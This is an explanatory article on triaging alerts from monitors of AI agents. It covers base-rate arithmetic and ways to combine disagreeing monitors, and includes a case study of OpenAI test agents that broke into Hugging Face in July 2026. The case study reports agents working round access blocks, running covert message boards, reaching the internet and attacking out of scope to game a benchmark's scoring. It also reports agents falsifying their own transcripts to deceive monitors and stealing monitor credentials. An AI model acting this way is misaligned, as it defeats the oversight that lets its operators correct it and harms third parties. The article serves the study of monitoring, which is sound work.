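# Triage and escalation of conflicting anomaly alerts in AI monitoring

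## What alert triage is and why it is hard

Alert triage means deciding what to do with the warnings that a monitoring system raises. Companies that run AI agents (language models that act through tools, for instance by editing files or running commands) have begun to monitor them with programs and other models, which can raise more warnings than people have time to examine. Most warnings concern harmless activity, so whoever does the triage has to find the few that concern something somebody ought to stop, often from partial evidence and sometimes while two monitors disagree. Computer security teams have had this problem for decades. AI laboratories began to face a serious form of it in 2026, the year OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

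### The basic terms

A *monitor* is any program, model or person that watches activity and can raise an alert. An *alert* is a monitor's report that something it watches looks abnormal or forbidden. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor of AI agents by three components: the part of the record it sees, how often it looks, and a scoring function that turns what it sees into a suspicion score, from 1 to 10 in that paper. The monitor raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold, which the operator sets taking into account how many false alerts the human reviewers can handle. A *chain-of-thought monitor* is a model that reads another model's written reasoning as well as its actions.

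A *real incident* is activity that would warrant intervention if someone fully understood it. Triage exists because nobody has that understanding when an alert arrives. *Triage* is the first decision on an alert, which is whether to close, investigate or escalate it. *Closing* an alert means ending work on it without passing it on. *Investigating* means gathering more evidence before deciding. *Escalating* means passing the alert to people with more authority or expertise, including the authority to stop the activity.

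Closing an alert and escalating it carry different risks. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, point out that a closed alert may get no further review, so an attack behind it can continue unnoticed. A needless escalation wastes an analyst's time, but the analyst finds out that it was needless.

"AI monitoring" can mean monitoring AI agents, as when a company logs what its coding agents do and looks for attempts to get round a restriction. It can also mean using AI to do the monitoring. Tsegai and colleagues, for example, study language models that read alerts about a company network and decide which ones a human analyst should see. The two meanings overlap when one model monitors another. Much of the evidence on triage comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks, because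 they have long kept alert logs and incident reports. The arithmetic of rare events applies equally to AI agents, but the rates researchers measured in those centres do not, because coding agents leave different records and break rules in different ways.

### From a logged event to an intervention

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, March 2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a model built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reads their sessions. The agents can access some company systems and inspect the code behind their own safeguards.

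In one session, an agent hit an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that none of them looked obviously wrong, then finally switched to an approach that complied. The log of such a session contains the messages from the user, developer and agent, along with the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, a monitoring model reads the log and compares the agent's actions with the user's intent and the company's security and compliance rules. If something looks wrong, the model assigns a category and severity level and alerts a team, which then investigates. The model therefore does part of the triage, because people see only the sessions it flags. In this case, OpenAI concluded that the wording of the developer prompt (the standing instructions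 an operator gives the agent) had encouraged the behaviour, and rewrote it. Similar incidents still occurred afterwards, but less often.

A monitor that reads a session after it has ended cannot interrupt it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a later monitor for agents that work alone for hours or days. It follows the session as it happens and can pause the work and alert the user, who looks more closely and may let the agent continue. The user thus does the reviewing that specialist staff did under the March system.

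The March figures cover five months and tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation teams. Many came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming (the sustained, covert pursuit of a goal).

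A thousand alerts in five months is six or seven a day, from fewer than one session in 10,000, and a small team can read that many. It is much harder to tell how many real incidents the monitor missed. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others, but OpenAI conceded that it could not yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in open-ended traffic. Employees report only what they notice, so full agreement with them is weak evidence about incidents that both they and the monitor missed. The monitor's *coverage*, the share of relevant activity it could see, was above 99.9%. With traffic on this scale, the remainder could still be thousands of sessions, mostly in custom or local setups.

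### Why most alerts are false when incidents are rare

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions, of which 100 are real incidents. The *base rate*, the share of all monitored sessions that are real incidents, is then 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the monitor raises an alert on 80% of the real incidents (its *recall*) and on 2% of the harmless sessions (its *false-positive rate*).

| | Real incidents | Harmless sessions | Total |
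|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 80 | 1,998 | 2,078 |
| No alert | 20 | 97,902 | 97,922 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The monitor's *precision*, the share of its alerts that point to real incidents, is 80 out of 2,078, or about 4%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer without the table:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate) = 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.01998) ≈ 0.04

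Even with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, most alerts can be false, because harmless sessions far outnumber incidents. If one session in 1,000 is an incident, the odds of an incident before an alert are 1 to 999. An alert multiplies those odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the incident is real than if it is not. Here the ratio is 80% divided by 2%, or 40, so the odds after the alert are 40 to 999, roughly 1 to 25.

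Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for programs that detect break-ins to computers. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, the share of real alarms would drop to 58%. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson had no good counts of real intrusions, so he chose these inputs as reasonable guesses, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. In the table above, raising recall from 80% to 100% raises precision only from about 4% to 5%, while cutting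 the false-positive rate to a tenth raises it to 29%.

The lack of an alert looks reassuring for the same reason. Only 20 of the 97,922 sessions without an alert are real incidents, about 1 in 4,900, but those 20 make up a fifth of all real incidents.

Test results can make a monitor's alerts look more reliable than they would be in deployment. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in deployment but common in benchmarks, which need enough harmful cases to study. If half the sessions in a test set were harmful, 98% of the alerts from the monitor in the table would be correct. Pramod and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which does not depend on the proportion of harmful cases.

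### The alert budget

An *alert budget* is the number of false positives reviewers can handle per day. If the 100,000 sessions in the table were one day's traffic, reviewers would get 1,998 false positives. A team with a budget of 100 would have to raise the alert threshold until the false-positive rate fell to about 0.1%, and some of the 80 detected incidents would probably fall below the new threshold.

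*Recall within budget* is the share of real incidents an evaluator finds by going through the alerts from most to least suspicious until the false positives exceed the day's budget. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) applied this measure to a simulated technology company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Signatures, which are fixed patterns of known bad events, found 73% of the attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day. Within a budget of 100 false positives a day, they found 1%. A method that pools weak signals about linked people, devices and services, using rules already tuned to the site's normal activity, found 65% within a budget of one false positive a day. Canale treats the good results as best cases because the simulation logs every layer of the company and, by default, supplies every identifier needed to link the records. Even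 in this simulation, increasing the number of machines and users tenfold halved recall within the budget, because traffic grew while the reviewers' capacity stayed the same.

The budget has to cover all the monitors together. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, seven detectors were each allowed a 10% false-positive rate. Together they sent 47% of cases to review, close to the 52% expected if the detectors were independent. Adding a monitor can therefore make triage worse even when that monitor is at least as accurate as the others.

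The need to limit computing overhead also affects the design. The opinion piece *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites Anthropic's filters for forbidden model outputs. Anthropic cut their computing overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the small share that the light check flags. This approach depends on the quality of the light check, because the heavier analysis can't catch anything the light check misses.

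### Benign triggers

Some false positives come from bad rules or faulty tools, but others are *benign triggers*, alerts that correctly matched their pattern although the activity was legitimate. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres. One estimated that 99% of their alarms were false positives. The interviews suggested that most false positives were benign triggers. For example, a rule that detects vulnerable versions of Java fires correctly and often at companies that keep old Java because old systems depend on it.

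Harmless activity can match a rule written to detect attacks. One practitioner had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Every sale set off the rule against SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database, because the product's name matched the rule's pattern.

Benign triggers count as false positives in the table of sessions, but a more accurate detector will not remove them, because someone has to know that the activity was permitted. OpenAI's red-teaming alerts seem to be benign triggers, since the monitor correctly identified behaviour that staff had provoked on purpose.

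*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 14.4 million network alerts recorded between December 2020 and July 2022 at a US supercomputing centre with a security team of nine. At least 49% of the alerts were benign triggers. Some 2.7 million came from outside firms the centre had hired to test its defences. Another 27% recorded failed attacks. Successful attacks produced 1,114 alerts, or 0.01%, far below the 4% in the worked example.

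Those 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 of them. The number of alerts is therefore a poor measure of the number of incidents. A triager who closed 1,100 alerts from the largest attack and escalated the remaining one would score very badly per alert but would still have reported the attack.

### Disagreement, partial views and ambiguity

People speak of conflicting alerts in three situations that call for different work.

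Two monitors contradict each other when they have access to the same activity but classify it differently. One might flag a coding session as an attempt to evade a restriction, while the other classifies it as ordinary debugging. In Pramod and colleagues' terms, the monitors share a view but differ in their scoring functions. Collecting the same log again will not resolve the disagreement. The triager needs to know how reliable each monitor is on similar cases and whether the two tend to make the same mistakes.

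Two monitors can seem to disagree when both are right, because each sees only part of the activity. Canale describes an attack that begins with a stolen login session, turns into a credential for the company's production systems, and ends in a program that reads data it should not. Each step appears in a different system's log, and none is conclusive alone. A long task can also spread the evidence over time. OpenAI reports that after a scanner blocked an authentication token, one of its agents split the token into two fragments, obfuscated them and put the token back together while the program ran. A monitor that checks single actions may not flag any of those steps. Sometimes nobody holds the whole record. Srikumar and Nguyen observe that the data on a bank's agents can sit with several companies that do not share it. The triager has to combine the evidence and check whether a monitor that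 raised no alert could have seen the activity. At the supercomputing centre, 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 raised no relevant network alert. Account owners noticed two of them, and other people or tools found the rest.

An alert can also be ambiguous when there is only one monitor and its data is complete. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a huge surge in ICMP traffic, the messages that network devices use to test connections and report errors. The networking team at the next desks could not explain it. The cause was a new security tool that someone had installed without telling anyone. A second detector would only have confirmed the surge, because the analysts were missing a fact about their own organisation. Such facts can be impossible to recover later. Yang and colleagues went through the supercomputing centre's alert categories with two of its analysts,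 and for 24% of the alerts they still could not establish a cause.

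## How warnings were handled before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI staff had already seen parts of the behaviour that led to the breach, once in late May and twice more in the next six weeks. After each sighting, the agents carried on or soon resumed. The fullest record of who saw what is in OpenAI's technical report and its blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on 26 August. Both are the company's accounts of its own conduct. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their brief did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards or its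 own investigation were.

The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and many were not supposed to reach the internet or each other. They installed software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could reach the internet to download packages, and many agents shared one login to it. This let agents leave messages for each other and pass requests to the internet, neither of which OpenAI had intended.

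The agents involved in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Some of the test's tasks may have no solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on those 198 looked for ways to cheat, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among them.

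| Date (2026) | Signal | What OpenAI did | Time from the first breach of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees message-board use and forbidden internet access | No decision on record | About six weeks before |
| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep | Investigated, let the evaluation run on | Two weeks before |
| 4–5 July | Server outage, then an alert | Repaired the server, resumed evaluations on 7 July | Six days before |
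| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | Asked whether its own data was affected | Five days after |
| 19 July | Alert about identity-related activity | Investigated, stopped the evaluations | Eight days after |

### The sighting in late May

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, and left a note on Artifactory asking others to upload it. Agents in other sandboxes found such notes the next day, and the notes grew into a message board. The shared login already let agents write files, so a monitor looking for break-ins would have had little to flag in their use of the board. By 26 May agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the board.

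Around that time, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or describe its response, including whether it reported the activity to anyone. The team could not have known that agents would attack another company, but it could have recognised the internet access as a violation because it broke a restriction already in force.

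While nobody acted on the sighting, the hole in the network stayed open and training may have been strengthening the same behaviour in the model. These were reinforcement learning runs, in which a model receives rewards for succeeding at tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever worked. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, and thinks this probably made the idea of using Artifactory as a message board more obvious to the agents. One of the models it began training in May and June, which it calls an internal-only research model, went on to drive the July attack. Repairing the server later could not remove any behaviour the model had already learned.

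### The accurate alert of 27 June

On the evening of 26 June (UTC), agents taking ExploitGym used another flaw to gain administrator rights on Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. The next day a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which ones respond.

Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the run was using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

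The tool had detected real activity, and the responders confirmed it, found its source and judged it tolerable. A more accurate detector would not have changed that. OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons, but an obvious possible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a port sweep from one of its runs looks like a benign trigger. The message board and the pivot fit that explanation much less well, because the test called for neither, and the activity as a whole was a real incident.

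The responders apparently did not see the administrator accounts, which were then less than a day old. The earliest date OpenAI gives for staff finding evidence of an administrator-level compromise is 5 July. The first confirmed case of agents running their own code on the server was on 29 June, two days after the alert. The server was already being used as a pivot, and checking its accounts might have exposed the compromise before then, though OpenAI does not say whether anyone tried.

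The agents' own reasoning contained further evidence. Wijk and colleagues read the transcript of the agent believed to have been the first to gain administrator access, on 26 June. In it, the agent remarks that agents on different tasks have made a bulletin board and are trying to help one another. Someone reading that transcript on 27 June would have learned that the board connected agents on separate tasks, which a port-sweep alert cannot show.

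### The repair and restart of 5–7 July

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made Artifactory unavailable. An alert followed on 5 July. During the recovery, responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and plug-ins that could run commands, and recognised that the server had been compromised at administrator level. The same day they took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the requests agents could make. They brought a rebuilt server online and reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's developer. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

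This looks like a competent response to a compromised server, and it was far more vigorous than anything before it. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response were not aware of the message board or of the significance of the communication between agents. The June responders had found the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in use in May, but that information had not reached the people who decided on the restart.

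It is unclear how the information about the board got lost. The June record may have left the board out, or it may have mentioned the board in a file that nobody connected with the July outage. These two failures would need different remedies. OpenAI was still reviewing the matter when it published its account.

If the leaders had known that supposedly isolated agents had been coordinating for weeks, they would have had to ask whether the agents would find another way to do it. Someone who sees only a hijacked server will just find and fix the flaw that let the intruder in. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect, which removed the visible sign of the coordination without anyone having dealt with the problem. The leaders might still have restarted, but they would have considered the risk of further coordination first.

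The repair held for a few hours. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and OpenAI puts the first successful internet connection at 00:06. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had a message board again, this time writing their messages into folder names.

### The breach

The board grew quickly. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Almost all were copies of the internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, running here with reduced safeguards.

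On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed on the public internet, and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on it. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one component to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They copied private code and a limited amount of private data.

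Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly seeking information about how ExploitGym scored its tasks. Within hours, agents had worked out how to compute the answers directly, but they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. In many transcripts, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined in anyway, though some refused.

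OpenAI lists no alert from these days, and its staff played no known part in ending the attack. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect an external process killed them, but they do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

METR and Redwood based their findings on about 1,300 transcripts, which their investigators studied over six days at OpenAI. Most were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. They warn that it made mistakes they may not have caught. They found that about 7% of the transcripts were partly falsified, so that an agent appeared to run one command while the machine ran another. All the cases they found were small tests, but anyone triaging an alert from such a record needs to know that the agent could alter it. OpenAI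 states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This statement comes in a passage about training and may not cover the July evaluations. If it does, it is hard to reconcile with the transcripts METR received.

### Two halves of one case, 16–20 July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) attributed the entire intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company had not determined which language model powered it.

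OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached its data. Eleven days before the disclosure, OpenAI's responders had found that agents had taken over an internal server, and OpenAI was still running cyber evaluations. The connection was less obvious on 17 July than it seems now, because OpenAI's leaders believed they had fixed the server and any number of groups could have been running attack agents. Searching OpenAI's outbound traffic for connections to Hugging Face would probably have taken little effort, but the company's account mentions no such search before the next alert.

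That alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, when the monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related activity involving Artifactory. The cause was a new attack on OpenAI's own network, separate from the chain of events that had led to the Hugging Face breach. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. They also took control of an underlying host machine and created another administrator account.

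On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept in an account on an outside storage service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after an intrusion into its own systems. The match suggested a connection but did not prove one, because some of the credentials in the case had been available on the public internet. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had turned up the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account, a combination that would have been hard to explain innocently.

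Before the companies exchanged records, Hugging Face could see the damage but could not identify the model behind it, while OpenAI could see its agents misbehaving without knowing what they had done elsewhere. The exchange supplied the missing information better than another internal alert at either company would have. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July, ten days after the breach began.

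### Judging the decisions without the outcome

OpenAI writes in its technical report that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its blog post it writes that they "should have". The second claim is stronger because it judges the people who made the decisions. It therefore needs evidence of how things looked to them, not only evidence that an earlier response was possible.

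The alerts that came before the breach are now known, but OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff investigated in the same months and rightly left alone. Without that count, nobody outside can estimate how strongly a port sweep pointed to a real incident, and looking only at the alerts that preceded the breach makes them all seem like stronger evidence than they were. If cyber evaluations set off port-sweep alerts every week and none had ever mattered, the on-call staff in June were following a sensible pattern, but if the June alert was the only one of its kind all year, their advice is much harder to defend.

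Some criticisms hold regardless of the outcome. The team in May saw agents doing something OpenAI had forbidden. The responders in June knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network in ways the test did not call for. The decision to restart on 7 July was poorly informed because the leaders lacked a fact that their colleagues had established.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the models broke out, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees say that no additional security protocols followed. The newspaper viewed the messages. Since the executives did reply, "overruled"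 may be more accurate than the title's "ignored".

The two employees were describing a gap in monitoring, so there was no single event to triage. The gap was real, since OpenAI confirms that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the evaluations in the incident. The coverage of over 99.9% that OpenAI had reported in March was for internal coding agents, not these evaluations. The emails are therefore evidence that the weakness was visible before the incident, but they do not establish that the monitoring the employees wanted would have caught these agents.

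Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told The New York Times that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He said it keeps evolving its security practices but recognises "a need to move faster". In these remarks, he neither confirmed nor disputed the exchange of emails.

### Would a chain-of-thought monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The claim about detection is quite believable. By the early morning of 10 July, a day before the first confirmed disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data, agents had been reaching the internet for two days and using the new message board for a day and a half. They had also broken into an application that a customer was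 running on Modal, a cloud computing company.

The agents were also open about the board in their reasoning. One described it as "a covert mailbox among agents". Wijk and colleagues found that agents who worked hard to falsify their recorded actions showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. The falsification techniques also spread through the board, so a monitor could have found the board's first messages before its own records became less reliable.

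OpenAI based the claim on a retrospective analysis in which it used findings from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. OpenAI does not say whether the deployed system includes those improvements. If it does, OpenAI tested the monitor on the same incident it had used to improve it, so a good result is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in a different kind of incident. OpenAI itself expects that future incidents may not resemble this one.

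OpenAI also doesn't give a false-positive rate, which matters a great deal here because agents in a cyber evaluation write about exploits and stolen access as part of their assignment. The July runs launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 of them had followed the rules and the monitor had wrongly flagged 1%, the security team would have received 200 needless pages mixed in with the important one. A more convincing test would run the unchanged early-July monitor on the July transcripts and on a large set of uneventful cyber evaluations, then count the pages from each.

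The METR and Redwood investigation gives further reason for caution because its GPT-5.6 Sol classifiers missed some of the falsified actions, including some by the agent that had started the main message board. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The classifiers were reviewing a huge archive after the fact, which is harder than spotting the first forbidden connection, so the comparison is loose.

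OpenAI claims that the monitor would have paged someone, but not that the page would have prevented the breach. The events of 27 June support that caution. An alert reached responders that day, two weeks before the breach, and they found the message board and the pivot but let the run continue. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The June responders had confirmed that the activity was real, but whether the new rule would have made them pause it depends on whether "false positive" includes real activity that the person on call considers harmless.

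## Combining alerts that disagree

A company may have several monitors on one agent, and they will often disagree. Whoever does the triage then has to combine an alert from one monitor and no alert from another into a single judgement of how likely the incident is to be real. The formulas for this are short, but they all assume that the monitors are working and check for the same thing.

### Checks to make before any arithmetic

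The triager first has to establish that the alerts are about the same agent. Logs record accounts, devices and processes, which someone has to link to whoever was using them. In Canale's simulated company, if the device inventory is missing, a person's laptop and account become two unrelated entries, each with half the evidence. The method that pools evidence then produced 64% more false positives. AI agents can make this worse by sharing accounts. An alert about the shared login to OpenAI's Artifactory server could have concerned any agent that used that login.

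The alerts also have to cover the same period. A clean result from 09:00 does not contradict an alert from 11:00. A log that arrives late can make two monitors appear to disagree for an hour.

Monitors sometimes disagree because they check different things. Suppose a network monitor flags a port sweep, while a second monitor, which compares an agent's actions with its assignment, raises no alert. If the agent was assigned to attack a test network, both can be right, because it did sweep the ports and had permission to. The important question is whether the sweep went beyond the test network, and perhaps neither monitor checks that.

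Finally, one of the monitors may be broken, or the record it reads may be false. A triager can quickly test a monitor by sending it a harmless event that it should flag. Agents can also interfere deliberately, as some did when they falsified parts of their July transcripts. A triager who finds that a monitor is broken should leave it out of the calculation, because the absence of an alert from it is not evidence that nothing is wrong.

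### Multiplying the odds

For monitors that pass these checks, Bayes' rule in odds form gives the combined estimate:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of A's result × likelihood ratio of B's result

The company in the earlier example has 100,000 sessions, a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and a monitor, here called A, with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. An alert from A raises the odds from 1:999 to 40:999, a probability of 3.85%.

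Monitor B has a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, and it raises no alert on this session. Silence has a likelihood ratio as well. B is silent on 40% of real incidents and 99% of harmless sessions, so the ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.40. The odds drop to roughly 16 to 999 and the probability to 1.6%. (This holds only if B could see the session. Silence from a monitor that could not see it is no evidence either way.)

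If B had also raised an alert, its ratio would have been 0.60 ÷ 0.01, or 60. The odds would have been 2,400 to 999, a probability of about 71%.

Counting sessions gives the same results and also shows where the incidents are:

| Monitor A | Monitor B | Real incidents | Harmless sessions | Probability of a real incident |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | Alert | 48 | 20 | 71% |
| Alert | Silent | 32 | 1,978 | 1.6% |
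| Silent | Alert | 12 | 979 | 1.2% |
| Silent | Silent | 8 | 96,923 | 0.008% |

The two monitors disagree on 44 of the 100 real incidents. A team that closed every alert raised by only one monitor would miss all 44. It would find them by investigating every disagreement, but would also have to read 2,957 harmless sessions. When A flags a session and B does not, B's result lowers the probability of a real incident, but that probability is still 1.6%, about 16 times that of a session picked at random. Whether that justifies an investigation depends on how much harm a missed incident would do compared with the effort of investigating.

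### Monitors that repeat each other

The 71% figure is based on the assumption that the monitors are independent: a false alarm from A doesn't make one from B more likely, and when an incident is real, one monitor catching it doesn't make the other more likely to catch it. Monitors built on the same model or the same data usually aren't independent. If two monitors use the same language model, the same odd phrase in a log can mislead both. Two monitors that learned from the same examples will have the same gaps, and two that read the same transcript will both miss whatever the agent falsified in it.

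In the extreme case, B flags only sessions that A has also flagged. B can still catch 60 of the 100 real incidents and flag 999 harmless sessions, so its recall and false-positive rate are unchanged. But A has now flagged all of those sessions too, so the probability that a session flagged by both is a real incident is 5.7% instead of 71%. Testing each monitor separately will not reveal this difference, so a team has to run both on the same labelled sessions and count the harmless ones that both flag. If the count is far above the 20 expected if the monitors were independent, the team cannot simply multiply the ratios.

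*IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on networked medical devices, measures how often one monitor repeats another's false alarm. A monitor that read only the ECG, the electrical trace of the heart, raised an alarm in 15% of normal stretches. When the bedside monitor had already raised a false alarm, the rate was 40–52%, depending on the kind of alarm. Using the 15% figure to judge how much the ECG monitor's alarm confirmed the bedside monitor's would therefore overstate the confirmation about threefold.

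Requiring an ECG and an optical pulse sensor to agree before raising an alarm cut the alarm rate in normal stretches from 15% to 3.7%. This protects less well against someone who can tamper with both sensors. An attack that replayed recordings on both channels together suppressed 48% of these alarms. The equivalent for AI agents would be one monitor that reads the transcript and another that reads network traffic, provided the agent cannot alter both records.

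When nobody knows how much two sources overlap, one safeguard is an *idempotent* rule, under which combining a piece of evidence with itself leaves it unchanged. Multiplying odds is not idempotent, so counting A's alert twice by mistake would raise the probability from 3.85% to 62%. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, introduced an idempotent "cautious rule" for sources that are reliable but may overlap. Destercke and Dubois, in *Idempotent merging of Belief Functions*, describe idempotence as the usual requirement when people know little about the dependence between sources. A rough version for triage is to group the monitors that share a model or data, keep only the strongest alert from each group, and multiply across groups. This discards some real confirmation within a group, but it prevents five copies of one model from producing near-certainty.

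### Voting

A vote needs no estimate of any monitor's recall or false-positive rate, which makes it attractive when nobody has measured them. The effect of a voting rule still depends on those rates. For three independent monitors, each as accurate as A, the results on the same 100,000 sessions are:

| Alert when | Recall | False-positive rate | Real incidents found, of 100 | False positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
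| A alone fires | 0.8 | 0.02 | 80 | 1,998 |
| Any one of three fires | 0.992 | 0.059 | 99 | 5,875 |
| At least two of three fire | 0.896 | 0.0012 | 90 | 118 |
| All three fire | 0.512 | 0.000008 | 51 | 1 |

Alerting only when at least two of three monitors flag a session produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed incidents than relying on a single monitor. A false alarm requires two monitors to make a rare error on the same session, while a real incident is caught if any two of the three detect it, and each is likely to. This rule suits monitors that watch the same activity but fail for different reasons, when people have little time for review.

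Acting on any one alert makes sense if a miss would be very harmful and a second look takes little effort, for instance when a slower automatic analysis checks the alerts before anyone reads them. If people are the only reviewers, nearly 6,000 false positives would overwhelm them. Requiring all three alerts suits an automatic action that is hard to undo and that no person will check first, such as deleting an agent's files. About half the real incidents will not trigger all three, so they need another route to a reviewer.

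Voting works badly when the monitors are specialists. If an attack leaves traces only in the network log, only the network monitor can flag it, and a two-of-three vote will always discard the alert. The system then has to either accept any single alert or add up the monitors' scores in a way that lets one very strong signal be enough. The table's figures are also wrong if the monitors are copies of each other, because three identical copies of A would have a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 under all three rules.

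Voting among partly overlapping detectors can still be useful, as *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) found in intrusion detection. Its system, ProvFusion, analyses records of how programs, files and network connections affect one another. It scores each item from three views, and its three groups of detectors use the views singly, in pairs and all together. Each group caught distinct patterns, and combining them gave broader coverage with fewer false alarms. The best weights for summing the scores varied between datasets, and voting reduced the need to retune them. Because the detector groups share views, their errors are probably related, so the gains in the table above are too optimistic for a design like this.

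### Adding up weak alerts

Some attacks never produce an alert strong enough to count as a vote. An agent might install an unfamiliar package, read a dataset it has never used and try to reach a blocked address. Each of these often happens innocently, but it is more suspicious when one agent does all three.

*Noisy-OR* scoring keeps a risk score r between 0 and 1 for each agent and updates it with every alert:

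r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Here w is the weight of the new alert. The term 1 − r is the gap between the current score and certainty, and each alert reduces it by the fraction w. The score never passes 1, and the order of the alerts makes no difference unless the score fades over time.

Suppose three rules fire on one agent within a few minutes, each with a weight of 0.4. The score rises from 0 to 0.40, then 0.64, then 0.78. In Canale's system, a person, device or service triggers an alert at 0.7, as long as two distinct signals support it or a single one weighs at least 0.5. The agent therefore triggers an alert when the third rule fires.

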